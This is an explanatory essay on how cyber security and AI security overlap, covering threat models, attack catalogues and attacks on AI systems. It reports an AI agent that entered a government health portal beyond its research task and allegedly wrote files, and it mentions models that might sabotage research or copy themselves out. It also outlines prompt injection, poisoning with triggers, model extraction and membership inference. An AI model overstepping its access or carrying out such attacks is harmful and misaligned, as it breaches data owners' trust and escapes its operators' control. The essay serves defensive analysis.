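# Cyber security and AI security: what they share and whether to handle them together

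## What cyber security and AI security protect

Cyber security protects computers, networks and data against people or programs that attack them. AI security protects AI systems against deliberate attack. The two overlap because an AI system is software on networked computers, and whoever breaks into the computers can often reach the AI. They differ because part of an AI system is a mathematical model that nobody wrote line by line, and because some AI systems now take actions on other people's computers. An organisation that builds or uses AI therefore has to decide how far one team, with one set of methods, can do both jobs.

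### The basic terms

Security specialists usually say they protect three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The *information security* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives protecting all three as the purpose of the work. US law defines each of them (*44 USC 3532*, reproduced by OpenJurist).

Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the information. A clerk who reads colleagues' salary files without permission breaches it. So does a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which amounts to copying the model itself.

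Integrity means that nobody changes or destroys information improperly. A fraudster who swaps the account number on a supplier's invoice breaches it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes an attacker who poisons a medical system's training data to skew its diagnoses. This is harder to detect than the altered invoice. The hospital can check that nobody has changed the model's weights since training, but the check will pass because the data was poisoned before the model was trained.

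Availability means that people can access the information when they need it. Criminals take away availability when they encrypt a firm's files and demand a ransom. Lin and colleagues' example for AI is an attack that jams the links self-driving cars use to exchange data with their surroundings.

A vulnerability is a condition that lets someone violate a system's security policy. *Vulnerability*, a definition from CERT/CC, the flaw-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, covers unwritten policies as well as written ones. It lists configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems as causes, alongside software defects. An email assistant that obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in a message is vulnerable even if all its code works as its programmers intended, because its owner assumed that only the owner could give it orders.

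A threat model sets out what needs protecting, from whom, and by which routes an attack might come. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for laboratories that expect the best-equipped attackers, mainly considers a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The adversaries are states that want the laboratory's models or want to keep a rival from having them. Their routes include disloyal staff, tampered supplies, physical break-ins and inputs designed to compromise the AI itself. A school with a chatbot for parents' questions would write a much shorter threat model.

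A credential is a password, key or token that a computer uses to verify who is making a request. The computer checks only the credential, so a program that finds an administrator's password in a stray file can do whatever the administrator can do. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to stop the program inside it from affecting anything outside.

### The parts of an AI system

One example of an AI system is a company's assistant that reads email and books travel. Its *training data* are the texts the model learned from, and its *weights* are the result of that learning. Its *prompt* is everything the model receives while in use: the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, and any email or web page the assistant opens. Its *tools* are what it uses to act, here a browser and an email account, and a model with tools is an AI agent. The *surrounding software* passes text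 to the model, carries out the actions the model selects, and keeps the records. "The model" means only the trained mathematical object, while "the AI system" means all of this together with the hardware.

Much of this inventory is ordinary computing and fails in the same ways as other computer systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes researchers who broke into a service for hosting AI models without special knowledge of machine learning. They got in through badly configured storage for software packages and insecure default settings, then gained higher privileges and moved across an environment that many customers shared. An intruder with enough such access could copy weights, tamper with training data or change the model's parameters directly. Ordinary programming errors also affect AI systems. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments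 and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, mentions one in which a value that was not a number made a vehicle accelerate out of control.

Khlaaf points out that an AI model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so engineers cannot predict its behaviour from the design as they could, at least in principle, with a conventional program. The practical consequence is that flaws in AI systems tend to be harder to predict, confirm, diagnose and document than flaws in other systems, according to *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft. Some are also hard to fix after discovery because they belong to the model or to the data behind it.

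### AI security and AI safety

AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intended. Lin and colleagues distinguish it from AI security by intent. They define a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and a secure system as one that keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability under intentional attack. A patient may be unable to tell whether a model misread an X-ray because of a smudge on the image, which is a safety problem, or because someone poisoned its training data to cause the error, which is a security problem.

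The difference between an accident and an attack matters to engineers even when the harm is the same, because a defence against accidents may not stop an attacker. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob recomputes the checksum from the message *m′* that he receives, and if CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, he knows that something went wrong on the way. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it, she can compute a new checksum with the same formula, and Bob won't detect the change. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Eve cannot produce a valid code without the key.

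Security failures and safety failures often occur together. When an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, the security failure causes a safety failure. A safety failure can also lead to a security failure, as when training makes a model too trusting and therefore easy for an attacker to manipulate.

A case from June 2026 is harder to classify. An agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, entered the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal during what *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) calls a health research task. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI and the Australian government disagreed about what the agent had done. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that OpenAI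 said its model had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Albanese also said that nobody believed at that stage that the agent had reached personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

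This was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its system did something harmful during a harmless task. For the Australian government, it was a cyber security incident that breached confidentiality and, if the allegation about the server is right, integrity as well. It was not a failure of AI security in the strict sense, because nobody had attacked an AI system.

The case also casts some doubt on intent as the dividing line. In choosing a defence, whether the source of the trouble adapts to obstacles probably matters more than whether it is malicious. Unlike noise on a telephone line, an agent with a goal may try one route after another until one works. A defence that assumes random error can therefore fail against the agent, much as the checksum fails against Eve, even though no person meant any harm.

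Cyber security has in fact never insisted on malice. The NIST glossary includes a definition of vulnerability under which an event may trigger the weakness by accident. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that the US government's definition of insider threat, from 2012, covers people who use authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and argues that AI models inside an organisation fall under it. (The Medicare agent was an outsider, so that definition would not have caught it.)

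Khlaaf instead defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. These definitions fit the Medicare case well, since the same event is a safety matter when the system in question is the agent and a security matter when it is the portal. Intent still matters for other purposes. Unlike a burglar, a company can offer to retrain or switch off its own agent and hand over the records of what the agent did.

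### Narrow and wide meanings of "AI security"

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, defines "AI security" differently from Lin and colleagues. It applies the term to everything that involves both cyber security and AI. That includes protecting model weights, as any definition would, but also measuring whether a model makes cyberattacks more likely, using AI to improve cyber defences, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. Lin and colleagues would class most work on containing such agents as safety, along with shutdown mechanisms and power-seeking behaviour.

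*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds accountability to the definition of AI security, and some people use the term to mean the effect of AI on national security. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a standard vocabulary ninth among the most cost-effective things the field could do.

The argument for the wide definition is that the same defences may serve several purposes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the laboratory as a distinct kind of insider threat, and says that the measures against them overlap substantially with those against hostile states. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) groups weight theft, human insiders and models that act on their own initiative together, and cites OpenAI's position that safeguards must withstand both malicious people and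 misaligned models, meaning models whose aims depart from what their developers intended. But the overlap is not complete, and its extent is still unknown because the current revision of the SL5 standard contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. *AI Security Priorities* also discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Those companies have a commercial interest in a broad definition of the field.

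The narrow meaning of "AI security" is more useful for deciding who should do what. If the term also covers containing rogue agents and using AI in cyber defence, the definition already partly settles whether to run AI security together with cyber security. The narrow meaning leaves that question open, and the other activities can be named for the role AI plays in them.

### Target, tool and actor

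AI plays three roles in security, which roughly match the three challenges Gekker and colleagues list. It is a *target* when someone attacks the AI system, for instance to steal its weights. It is a *tool* when a person uses it to attack or defend computers. It is an *actor* when it takes harmful steps that no person directed, as in the Australian case.

The NIST draft divides the field differently, into three focus areas: "Secure" (protecting AI systems), "Defend" (using AI in cyber defence) and "Thwart" (resisting attackers who use AI). The last two both treat AI as a tool. The draft covers agents as components to protect and as helpers in defence, but it has no separate focus area for agents that cause trouble unprompted.

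| Work | Role of AI | Lin and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues | Megas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping thieves away from model weights | Target | AI security | AI security | Secure |
| Using AI to sort security alerts | Tool | Neither safety nor security of AI | AI security | Defend |
| Resisting attackers who use AI | Tool | AI security where they misuse a model | AI security | Thwart |
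| Containing an agent that acts against its operator | Actor | Mostly AI safety | AI security | No separate area |

An AI agent can have more than one role in the same incident. Suppose an attacker plants text in what an agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions (prompt injection), and the agent then emails out confidential files. The agent is a target when it reads the text and a tool when it sends the files. Assigning the role step by step helps because the defences differ for each step.

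### Carries over, needs extending, does not fit

Security work consists of listing threats, choosing defences, testing, finding and repairing flaws, responding to incidents, writing requirements and assigning responsibility. Cyber security has established practices for each of these tasks. When AI is involved, each practice may apply unchanged, need extending or not fit.

1. A practice *carries over* if cyber security staff can follow it for an AI system as they would for any other, and the result means what it normally means. Limiting who can log in to a server works the same way whether the server holds weights or payroll records.
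2. A practice *needs extending* if its purpose and basic steps still make sense, but it would miss something important until someone adds new steps, new things to cover or new expertise. A company's inventory of its software is still worth keeping, but it now has to list models, prompts and agents too.
3. A practice *does not fit* if it rests on an assumption that is false for AI, so that staff could follow every step correctly and still get an empty or misleading result. Khlaaf's example is the use of vulnerability scores to rank the harms that a model causes. Such scores rate weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A model that treats one group of patients worse than another does its harm with no attacker present, and the score would measure the wrong thing.

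People will disagree most about whether a practice needs extending or does not fit. A workable test is to identify the assumption that fails and ask whether any addition to the practice would make its result trustworthy again. If so, the practice needs extending. Anyone who says that a practice does not fit should have to show why, because, as Gekker and colleagues argue, proven methods embody hard-won experience and new ones are worth building only where AI requires them.

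Whether a cyber security practice carries over to AI also usually depends on how it is used. An analyst can open a suspicious file in a sandbox as before, even if the file came from an AI company. But an agent whose job is to send email cannot do that job in a sealed sandbox, so someone has to decide which outside connections to allow and who monitors them.

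## Why AI and cyber security share a digital domain

### What a domain is

Armed forces divide the world into domains in which they operate. The UK Government's *Bite-size doctrine*, a summary of NATO's main doctrine, lists land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Conditions and ways of operating differ between domains, so each tends to acquire its own training, doctrine and commanders.

Cyberspace differs from the other four domains because people built it. *AJP-3.20*, NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations, defines it as all interconnected electronic systems that process, store or transmit data, together with the data, and includes systems not connected to any network. While a commander on land has to work with the existing terrain, the doctrine notes that defenders in cyberspace can reduce a risk by changing the domain itself, for example by disconnecting a server.

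The doctrine describes cyberspace in three layers:

- The *physical layer* is the hardware: computers, cables, routers. Every piece of it stands somewhere, and therefore in some country's jurisdiction.
- The *logical layer* is code and data, such as operating systems, applications and the protocols by which machines exchange messages.
- The *cyber-persona layer* is the accounts, addresses and aliases through which people act. One person can have several personas, and several people can share one.

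A cyberspace operation always involves the logical layer. Bombing a data centre does not count as one, even though it destroys the computers.

"Digital domain" is a looser term for much the same thing. The *Fact Sheet* from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF) on a new branch of the armed forces describes the domain as an arena of conflict whose threats can readily reach the physical world. For a company or a civilian ministry, the useful meaning is NATO's three layers without the military purpose: the machines, the code and data on them, and the accounts through which people and programs act.

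The word "domain" is a metaphor. *What's in a Name?* (2020), a study of US military documents, traces how "cyberspace", which a novelist coined in the early 1980s, became attached to "domain" in the mid-2000s. Once the Pentagon described computer networks as a place like the sea, it could pursue its familiar goal of superiority there. The study argues that this language strengthened the military's claim to a dominant role in cyber security and helped those who wanted a separate US Cyber Command. *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012) argues that treating cyberspace as a domain is the wrong way to think about what militaries can do with computers. Vasilescu (2026) argues more narrowly that the military idea of key terrain works well for cables and servers but loses coherence where code and personas matter more than hardware.

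The claim that AI and cyber security share a domain needs care, because the label alone can shift budgets and responsibilities, whether or not the two fields are closely alike.

### Where AI fits in the layers

AI systems have parts in all three layers. The chips are physical, while the weights, training data, prompt and surrounding software are logical. Someone can copy, delete or encrypt the weights like any other files. An AI agent also acts through personas. When the travel assistant sends a message from an employee's account, it shares a persona with the employee, and the recipient may be unable to tell which of them wrote the message.

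Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies. AI can steer cars and read X-rays, just as engines are used on land and at sea, but this range of uses does not make it a domain of its own. The claim to test is that AI systems run in the digital domain, whatever else they affect, and that AI security and cyber security therefore have enough in common to be handled together. Three arguments support this claim.

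### The same machines

An intruder can often reach an AI model through the ordinary computer systems around it, as happened in the break-in at the model-hosting service. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a vulnerability in a complex AI system will probably come from how the model and the software around it depend on each other, rather than from the model alone.

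Cyber security has expanded before to cover kinds of machine that were not designed with hackers in mind. The UK Government's *Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (2025) describes two cases. Cheap household devices went online with poor protection, and in 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, disrupted Twitter and Netflix. Britain later passed a law on the security of connected products. Industrial control equipment also became linked to ordinary computer systems, and the Stuxnet worm of 2010, a self-spreading program aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, showed that an attack through software could do physical damage.

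But sharing machines does not make AI wholly a cyber security matter. Bank ledgers run on the same machines, and a cyber security team can keep intruders out of a ledger without knowing whether the loans recorded in it are sound. It can also guard a medical model's weights without knowing whether the model's diagnoses are any good. Sharing machines is a strong reason to share the work of controlling who can reach, copy or change an AI system, but a much weaker reason to expect the same team to judge what the system produces.

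### Fast and cheap feedback

The second argument is about what AI can do to computers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) describes the cyber domain as "intrinsically digital", with a tight feedback loop between training an AI and using it.

A language model produces text, and computer commands can be written as text, so the model can act on a computer without a person entering the commands. The computer's response, such as whether a program ran or crashed or a login succeeded or failed, is also data. Developers can turn that response into a score and use it to train the model further, without anyone writing examples or marking answers by hand. Lohn names three sources of such data: normal operations, experiments set up for the purpose, and self-play, in which an AI fights simulated cyber battles against itself, much as game-playing programs taught themselves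 chess and Go.

AI systems can get feedback much faster in cyber security than in laboratory biology. A model can propose a change to a protein in seconds, but someone then has to get the materials, carry out the procedure and wait for cells to grow. If the experiment fails, the idea may have been bad or the dish may have been contaminated. Robots can take over the handling, but they can't do much to make cells divide faster. On a practice network, a login attempt can fail in a fraction of a second, and the developer can reset everything and run a thousand copies at once. Lohn mentions biology only in passing, as a field whose risks may be more directly disastrous, but the difference in feedback helps to explain why Lohn thinks cyber may see some of AI's largest and earliest effects.

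The loop works best where a computer can judge the result. A crash is easy to detect, but it is much harder to score whether a real defender would have noticed an intrusion, or whether a strange login came from a thief or an employee on holiday. Lohn points out that data on new attack tactics is always scarcer than data on old ones, and that nobody knows how useful artificially generated data will be across different parts of cyber security. Even a far more capable AI could not try passwords faster than its computing power allowed, or extract data faster than the connection could carry it.

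Lohn also allowed that AI might never become more than an error-prone assistant to human experts, but the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal did more than assist a human.

This argument applies to AI as a tool and as an actor, two of the three roles it can play in security. It gives cyber security teams a reason to understand AI agents even if their own organisation uses none, because they will meet agents that attack them, work alongside them or stray into their systems. The argument has little bearing on AI as a target, because knowing how well a model can break into computers doesn't help anyone stop an attacker from manipulating the model.

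### The easiest route

Someone who wants a company's customer records may be able to use a stolen password, a badly configured server or an instruction hidden in an email to the company's AI assistant. Only the last goes through a model, and the attacker has no reason to care about that difference. This is much of Sinha and colleagues' case for merging the red teams that test AI with those that test other software. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and one that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating a real attacker.

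Parts that are secure separately can be insecure together. An assistant that reads mail from strangers but cannot send anything has no obvious way to leak a file. If an assistant can send mail but reads only what its owner types, an attacker has no easy way to plant instructions in it. But if an assistant can both read strangers' mail and send its own, a stranger's message may cause it to leak a file. Conversely, engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add suitable controls.

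Sinha and colleagues argue that the vulnerabilities of AI and ordinary software do not differ in kind, even if the systems do. They are responding to people who see AI as different in kind, want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and fear that cyber security would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues' claim seems too strong, since their paper also lists failures specific to AI that need new testing techniques.

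Because an attacker will take whichever route is easiest, somebody has to look at the whole system and compare the routes into it. The person who knows how to close one route may not know how to close another. This argument applies only to attackers who have a choice of routes. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a poison will usually have to go through the model, because they want the model's own answer. The argument also doesn't apply when a system does harm with no attacker involved, since there is no easiest route to look for.

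### One request from login to reply

Suppose an employee asks the travel assistant to move Thursday's flight if the date of a conference has changed.

| Step | What happens | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Login | The identity service checks the employee's password and a code from the employee's phone | Ordinary software |
| 2. Permissions | The surrounding software looks up which mailbox the assistant may search and how much it may spend | Ordinary software |
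| 3. Assembly | The software joins the company's standing instructions and the employee's request into a prompt | Ordinary software |
| 4. First choice | The model produces a command to search the mailbox for the conference | Learned behaviour |
| 5. Search | The software checks that the command is allowed, runs it and adds the emails it finds to the prompt | Ordinary software |
| 6. Interpretation | The model produces a command to book a Friday flight, because an email gives a new date | Learned behaviour |
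| 7. Booking | The software compares the price with the limit, asks the employee to confirm and sends the order | Ordinary software |
| 8. Wording | The model produces the text of the reply | Learned behaviour |
| 9. Delivery | The software displays the reply and stores a record | Ordinary software |

Six of the nine steps are ordinary software, and the other three contain a good deal of it. At step 4, a program converts the prompt into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. Engineers can check this arithmetic like any other. But the choice to search the mailbox comes from the weights rather than from a line of code, and it can be a bad choice even when the arithmetic is correct.

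Three possible failures show how the two kinds of step interact. If a thief has the employee's password and phone, step 1 fails, and a cyber security team knows how to respond.

If a stranger emails instructions for the assistant to forward the employee's itinerary, the email enters the prompt at step 5 through a mail server that is working properly. It takes effect at step 6, where the stranger's words and the employee's are part of the same text. The ordinary software around the model can still prevent the harm by blocking anything sent outside the company, whatever command the model produces.

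The third failure has no attacker. An email says that the organisers considered Friday and decided against it, but the model misreads this and picks a Friday flight. The flight is within the price limit, and the employee confirms it without looking closely. The ordinary software, such as the price check, has worked correctly. It can limit how much a bad choice costs, but only a person who knew the right date could have caught this mistake.

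### Learned behaviour

According to Sinha and colleagues, common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as an unchecked input or a wrongly set permission. An investigator can usually identify the mistake afterwards. A model's failure may instead come from particular pieces of data whose effects appear only much later in the process. Some failures occur only in rare situations, and testers may not know how to find them. These difficulties arise because, as Khlaaf points out, a model's design does not specify what it will learn. This also helps to explain why many well-known weaknesses still have no patch.

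Models are opaque as well as unpredictable. People understand them mainly by comparing inputs with outputs, and research on their internal workings has left many problems open. Some ordinary software comes without readable source code, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, but an analyst can break it down into machine instructions, each with a fixed and documented meaning. The owner of a model can read every one of its weights and still not know why it produced a particular output.

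People may be a better comparison for AI models, since security teams already treat them as fallible and open to deception. Lohn remarks that human minds are opaque too, though shared experience helps people understand one another. An important difference is that a fraudster can't practise on a copy of a clerk, whereas Lohn notes that an attacker might test manipulation attempts billions of times on the target model, or a similar one, before using one that works. Training and warnings help somewhat with clerks but offer little protection against this kind of testing.

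### Harms outside the domain

A domain describes where an action takes place, but the harm may fall somewhere else. NATO recognises that the effects of a cyberspace operation can lie outside all three layers, in physical objects or in people's decisions. Cyber security has therefore always been about more than computers, but Sinha and colleagues observe that its red teams are mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation.

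AI can also cause harm without anyone breaking into a computer. A chatbot may worsen a user's mental health over weeks of conversation, or help someone develop a biological weapon. Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams consult psychologists or sociologists about the first kind of harm, and chemists or virologists about the second. They also want protection for testers, who may have to read the sort of material that distresses content moderators. Although they favour a merger, their advice implies that a cyber security team does not have all the knowledge it would need.

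Cyber security specialists disagree about how far their field extends. In *Securing converged technologies*, a study for the British government, Dwyer and Brough (2025) interviewed some who tied it closely to technical vulnerabilities and others who included the wider world of information, such as social media. An organisation that makes its cyber security team responsible for AI could therefore get quite different coverage depending on which kind of specialist runs the team.

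### How people recognise convergence

The UK Government review defines technology convergence as the tendency of originally unrelated technologies to become closely integrated, or even unified, as they develop. Experts are poor at spotting it in advance. In early 2025 Dwyer and Brough interviewed 16 specialists, most of them in cyber security, and held a workshop with four more, asking which technologies would converge and what that would mean for cyber security. The specialists relied on existing lists from NATO and the European Union. They named single technologies and some pairs, such as AI and biotechnology, but nobody named a group of three or more.

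They were more confident about how convergence happens. Six of them mentioned the smartphone, which faster processors and mobile networks made possible. New ways of selling software, the rise of social media and changing habits also shaped what it became and which threats came with it. In their view, technical capability alone does not determine whether technologies converge or how much the convergence matters.

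Nearly all the participants came from the researchers' own network, and Dwyer and Brough warn against generalising from them. The government's companion review used a more mechanical method. Its shortlist of 46 technologies yielded 1,035 possible pairs, too many to assess by hand, so the reviewers counted how often each pair appeared in Google Scholar results. Pairs involving AI were prominent, but this method has a similar limitation, because the count measures how much academics write about a pair, which may not reflect how dangerous it is.

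An organisation would probably learn more from its own practice than from such lists. Once someone in a company gives an AI assistant access to a mailbox, AI and email become a single security concern there.

Several interview participants complained of silos, and one said that "we shoot ourselves in the foot" by considering emerging technologies one at a time, which is an argument for bringing people together. Another, talking about AI and quantum technology in a single device, expected their security to stay separate: "They might be in one thing, but they're still isolated from each other." A review that Sinha and colleagues cite found that AI and cyber security red teams also work mostly independently, with their own researchers and conferences. They have not developed shared expertise, even though the systems they test run on the same kinds of machine.

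Sharing a digital domain does not determine how an organisation divides AI and cyber security work. Singapore has one military service for the digital domain. In March 2025, the defence minister inaugurated two commands within it (Ng, 2025, *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). One runs the armed forces' new AI centre, cloud computing and communications, and the other is responsible for cyber defence.

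## Listing the threats to a system that contains AI

A security team draws up a threat model before choosing any defences. Cyber security teams have done this for decades, and the same procedure works for a system that contains AI. But the threat model needs to cover more, because AI adds targets and ways to reach them that an experienced network defender may never have had to consider.

### Assets, entry points, attackers, paths and consequences

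For the company assistant that reads email and books travel, the team first lists the *assets*, the things worth protecting. The mailbox, the employees' passwords and the travel budget would be on the list even without AI. AI adds the prompt, the stored conversations and, if the company trained its own model, the weights and training data. The model's behaviour is also an asset, even though it isn't a file, because a fraudster who gets the assistant to favour a fake travel agency does damage without copying or deleting anything.

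*Entry points* are the places where an attacker can reach the system. In ordinary software, they include login pages, network connections and the packages that programmers install. A system that contains a model has all of these, and the model also takes in text from emails, web pages and training data, any of which a stranger may have written.

The team then lists likely attackers, what each one wants, and what each can already do. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop whose participants expected attacks on AI where beating a model earns money or gives a state an advantage. The AI system itself may also belong on the list. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. This is probably a low priority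 for a travel assistant, but it is not one for a laboratory training the most capable models.

A *path* is the series of steps from an entry point to an asset, and the *consequences* are what happens at the end of the path and to whom. Most of the work goes into tracing the paths, because you can't tell where to put a defence from lists of assets and attackers alone.

Musser and colleagues describe two difficulties that make such a list harder to write for AI. First, it is often unclear what counts as an attack. Sunglasses can defeat a facial recognition system, but most people who wear them are not trying to attack it. Second, a model's weaknesses depend on its training data, so retraining may add or remove them. The company therefore has to revisit its list when its supplier updates the model, even if the company's own code hasn't changed.

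### What the public catalogues add

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains two catalogues of attacks. ATT&CK covers intrusions into traditional IT environments, such as networks and cloud services. It sorts them into tactics, which are the intruder's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving those goals. ATLAS applies the same scheme to attacks on AI.

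Most of the tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK. According to Akto, a security vendor, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no meaningful equivalent in ATT&CK. Neither has to involve breaking into anything. An attacker may gain access to a model by becoming a customer and asking it questions. Staging is the preparation that follows, such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique in ATLAS. A technique can be labelled "feasible" because it worked in a research setting, so Akto's claim that every technique traces to something that actually happened is true only if laboratory demonstrations count. Anyone using ATLAS to set priorities should look at that label first. The number of case studies rose from 33 in September 2025 to 57 in EC-Council's later count, but the increase partly reflects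 how actively MITRE and its contributors collect them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes short lists of the most important security risks. In August 2026 it updated its list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists the risks in order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that assistants search, and careless handling of the model's output. "Excessive agency" means the system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires.

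OWASP has a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Several of its ten threats arise only because agents have memory, exchange messages with one another and can persuade people. False information planted in an agent's memory during one conversation can change its behaviour much later. A forged message from one agent can misdirect others. An agent's confident explanation can lead an employee to approve something harmful.

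| Catalogue | What it lists | An entry it might add for the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Steps in ordinary intrusions | A thief logs in with an employee's password and looks for an administrator's |
| ATLAS | Steps in attacks on AI | An outsider studies how the model responds, then prepares a text to mislead it |
| OWASP, language models | Risks in applications | The assistant can delete mail, although it only needs to read it |
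| OWASP, agents | Risks from acting, remembering and cooperating | A planted "preference" for one hotel steers bookings months later |

The catalogues overlap a good deal. Attacks through suppliers appear in all four, and prompt injection appears in the agent list as "agent goal hijack". OWASP has mapped its 2026 list to ATLAS and to the agent list, which helps a team avoid counting one threat three times. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends that teams consider ATLAS for threat modelling, because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But a team can treat a catalogue as a checkbox exercise too. The catalogues list possible attack steps, and only someone who knows the company's system can say which of them an attacker could combine.

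The 2026 edition of OWASP's ranking was the first to include incident data. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the public counts would also be low if experts overrate the threat, so they can't show which explanation is right.

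The evidence for excessive agency is firmer. The risk rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of Zenity, an agent security company, said in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Larry Maccherone, a software founder quoted by ReversingLabs, objects that an AI system with less freedom to act is less able to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of a system whose job is repairing software, but it is hard to see how being able to delete mail would help a travel assistant repair its security gaps.

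Misinformation ranks seventh on the OWASP list and is among the leading risks by number of incidents. A model can generate false information without an attacker, so the list covers some AI safety as well as AI security. A team that wants only a list of attacks has to separate the security risks from the safety risks.

### Ordinary attacks on AI assets

Many attacks on an AI system require no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker with an administrator's password can read an AI assistant's stored conversations or rewrite its standing instructions. An attacker with the key that a company's software uses to call a supplier's model can run up the company's bill.

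An attacker can also go through a supplier. Programmers build on packages that other people maintain, and malicious code in one of them runs with whatever access the company has given it. AI adds downloaded models and datasets to this supply chain, and some agents connect to new tools while they are running. Sotiropoulos and colleagues warn that attackers can poison these tools too, and the company can't catch this by checking its software before installing it.

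To steal a model's weights, a thief needs an account or machine that can read them and a connection over which to send them out. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions and study it at leisure for weaknesses.

ATT&CK covers most of these threats, and a cyber security team can list them for a model much as it would for a customer database. But someone has to tell the team where the AI assets are and what they are worth. Sinha and colleagues recommend valuing the assets before testing begins, and they list training methods and model designs among the things a thief might want.

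### Attacks on learned behaviour

Other attacks exploit what a model has learned, or how it learns, and can succeed even if every password is safe.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change how a model behaves. This works because the model adjusts its weights to fit its examples. The attacker may want the model to perform badly in general, or to misbehave only in response to a trigger. For example, a poisoned spam filter might let through any message containing a certain phrase. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this, because the filter works normally on all other messages. If the developer gathers training data from the public web, the attacker may be able to plant examples without breaking into any system.

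An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model fail. If *f* is an image classifier and *x* is a picture that it labels correctly, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The attacker also keeps the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, below a limit *ε* so that a person sees no difference. This is possible because the label depends on thousands of pixel values, and many tiny changes in the right directions add up. According to Musser and colleagues, researchers have fooled both image and voice recognition this way. Sinha and colleagues note that more than a decade of study has brought little progress in making image classifiers resist these attacks.

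*Model extraction* is copying a model through its answers. The attacker sends many inputs *x* to the model *f*, records each pair (*x*, *f*(*x*)) and trains a new model *g* on the pairs until it answers much as *f* does. The copy has different weights, and the attacker never accesses the original weights. OWASP includes model extraction under unbounded consumption because it takes many requests.

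*Training data extraction* recovers examples from the data a model was trained on. Models memorise some of these examples, especially repeated or unusual ones, and the right prompts can make them reproduce the text. A related attack, membership inference, tries only to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and an attacker can use that difference to infer whether the record was included. If the training data came from the patients of an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

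In the company's logs, the last two attacks can look like a customer asking questions. A team that searches only for unauthorised access would miss them, because the access was authorised.

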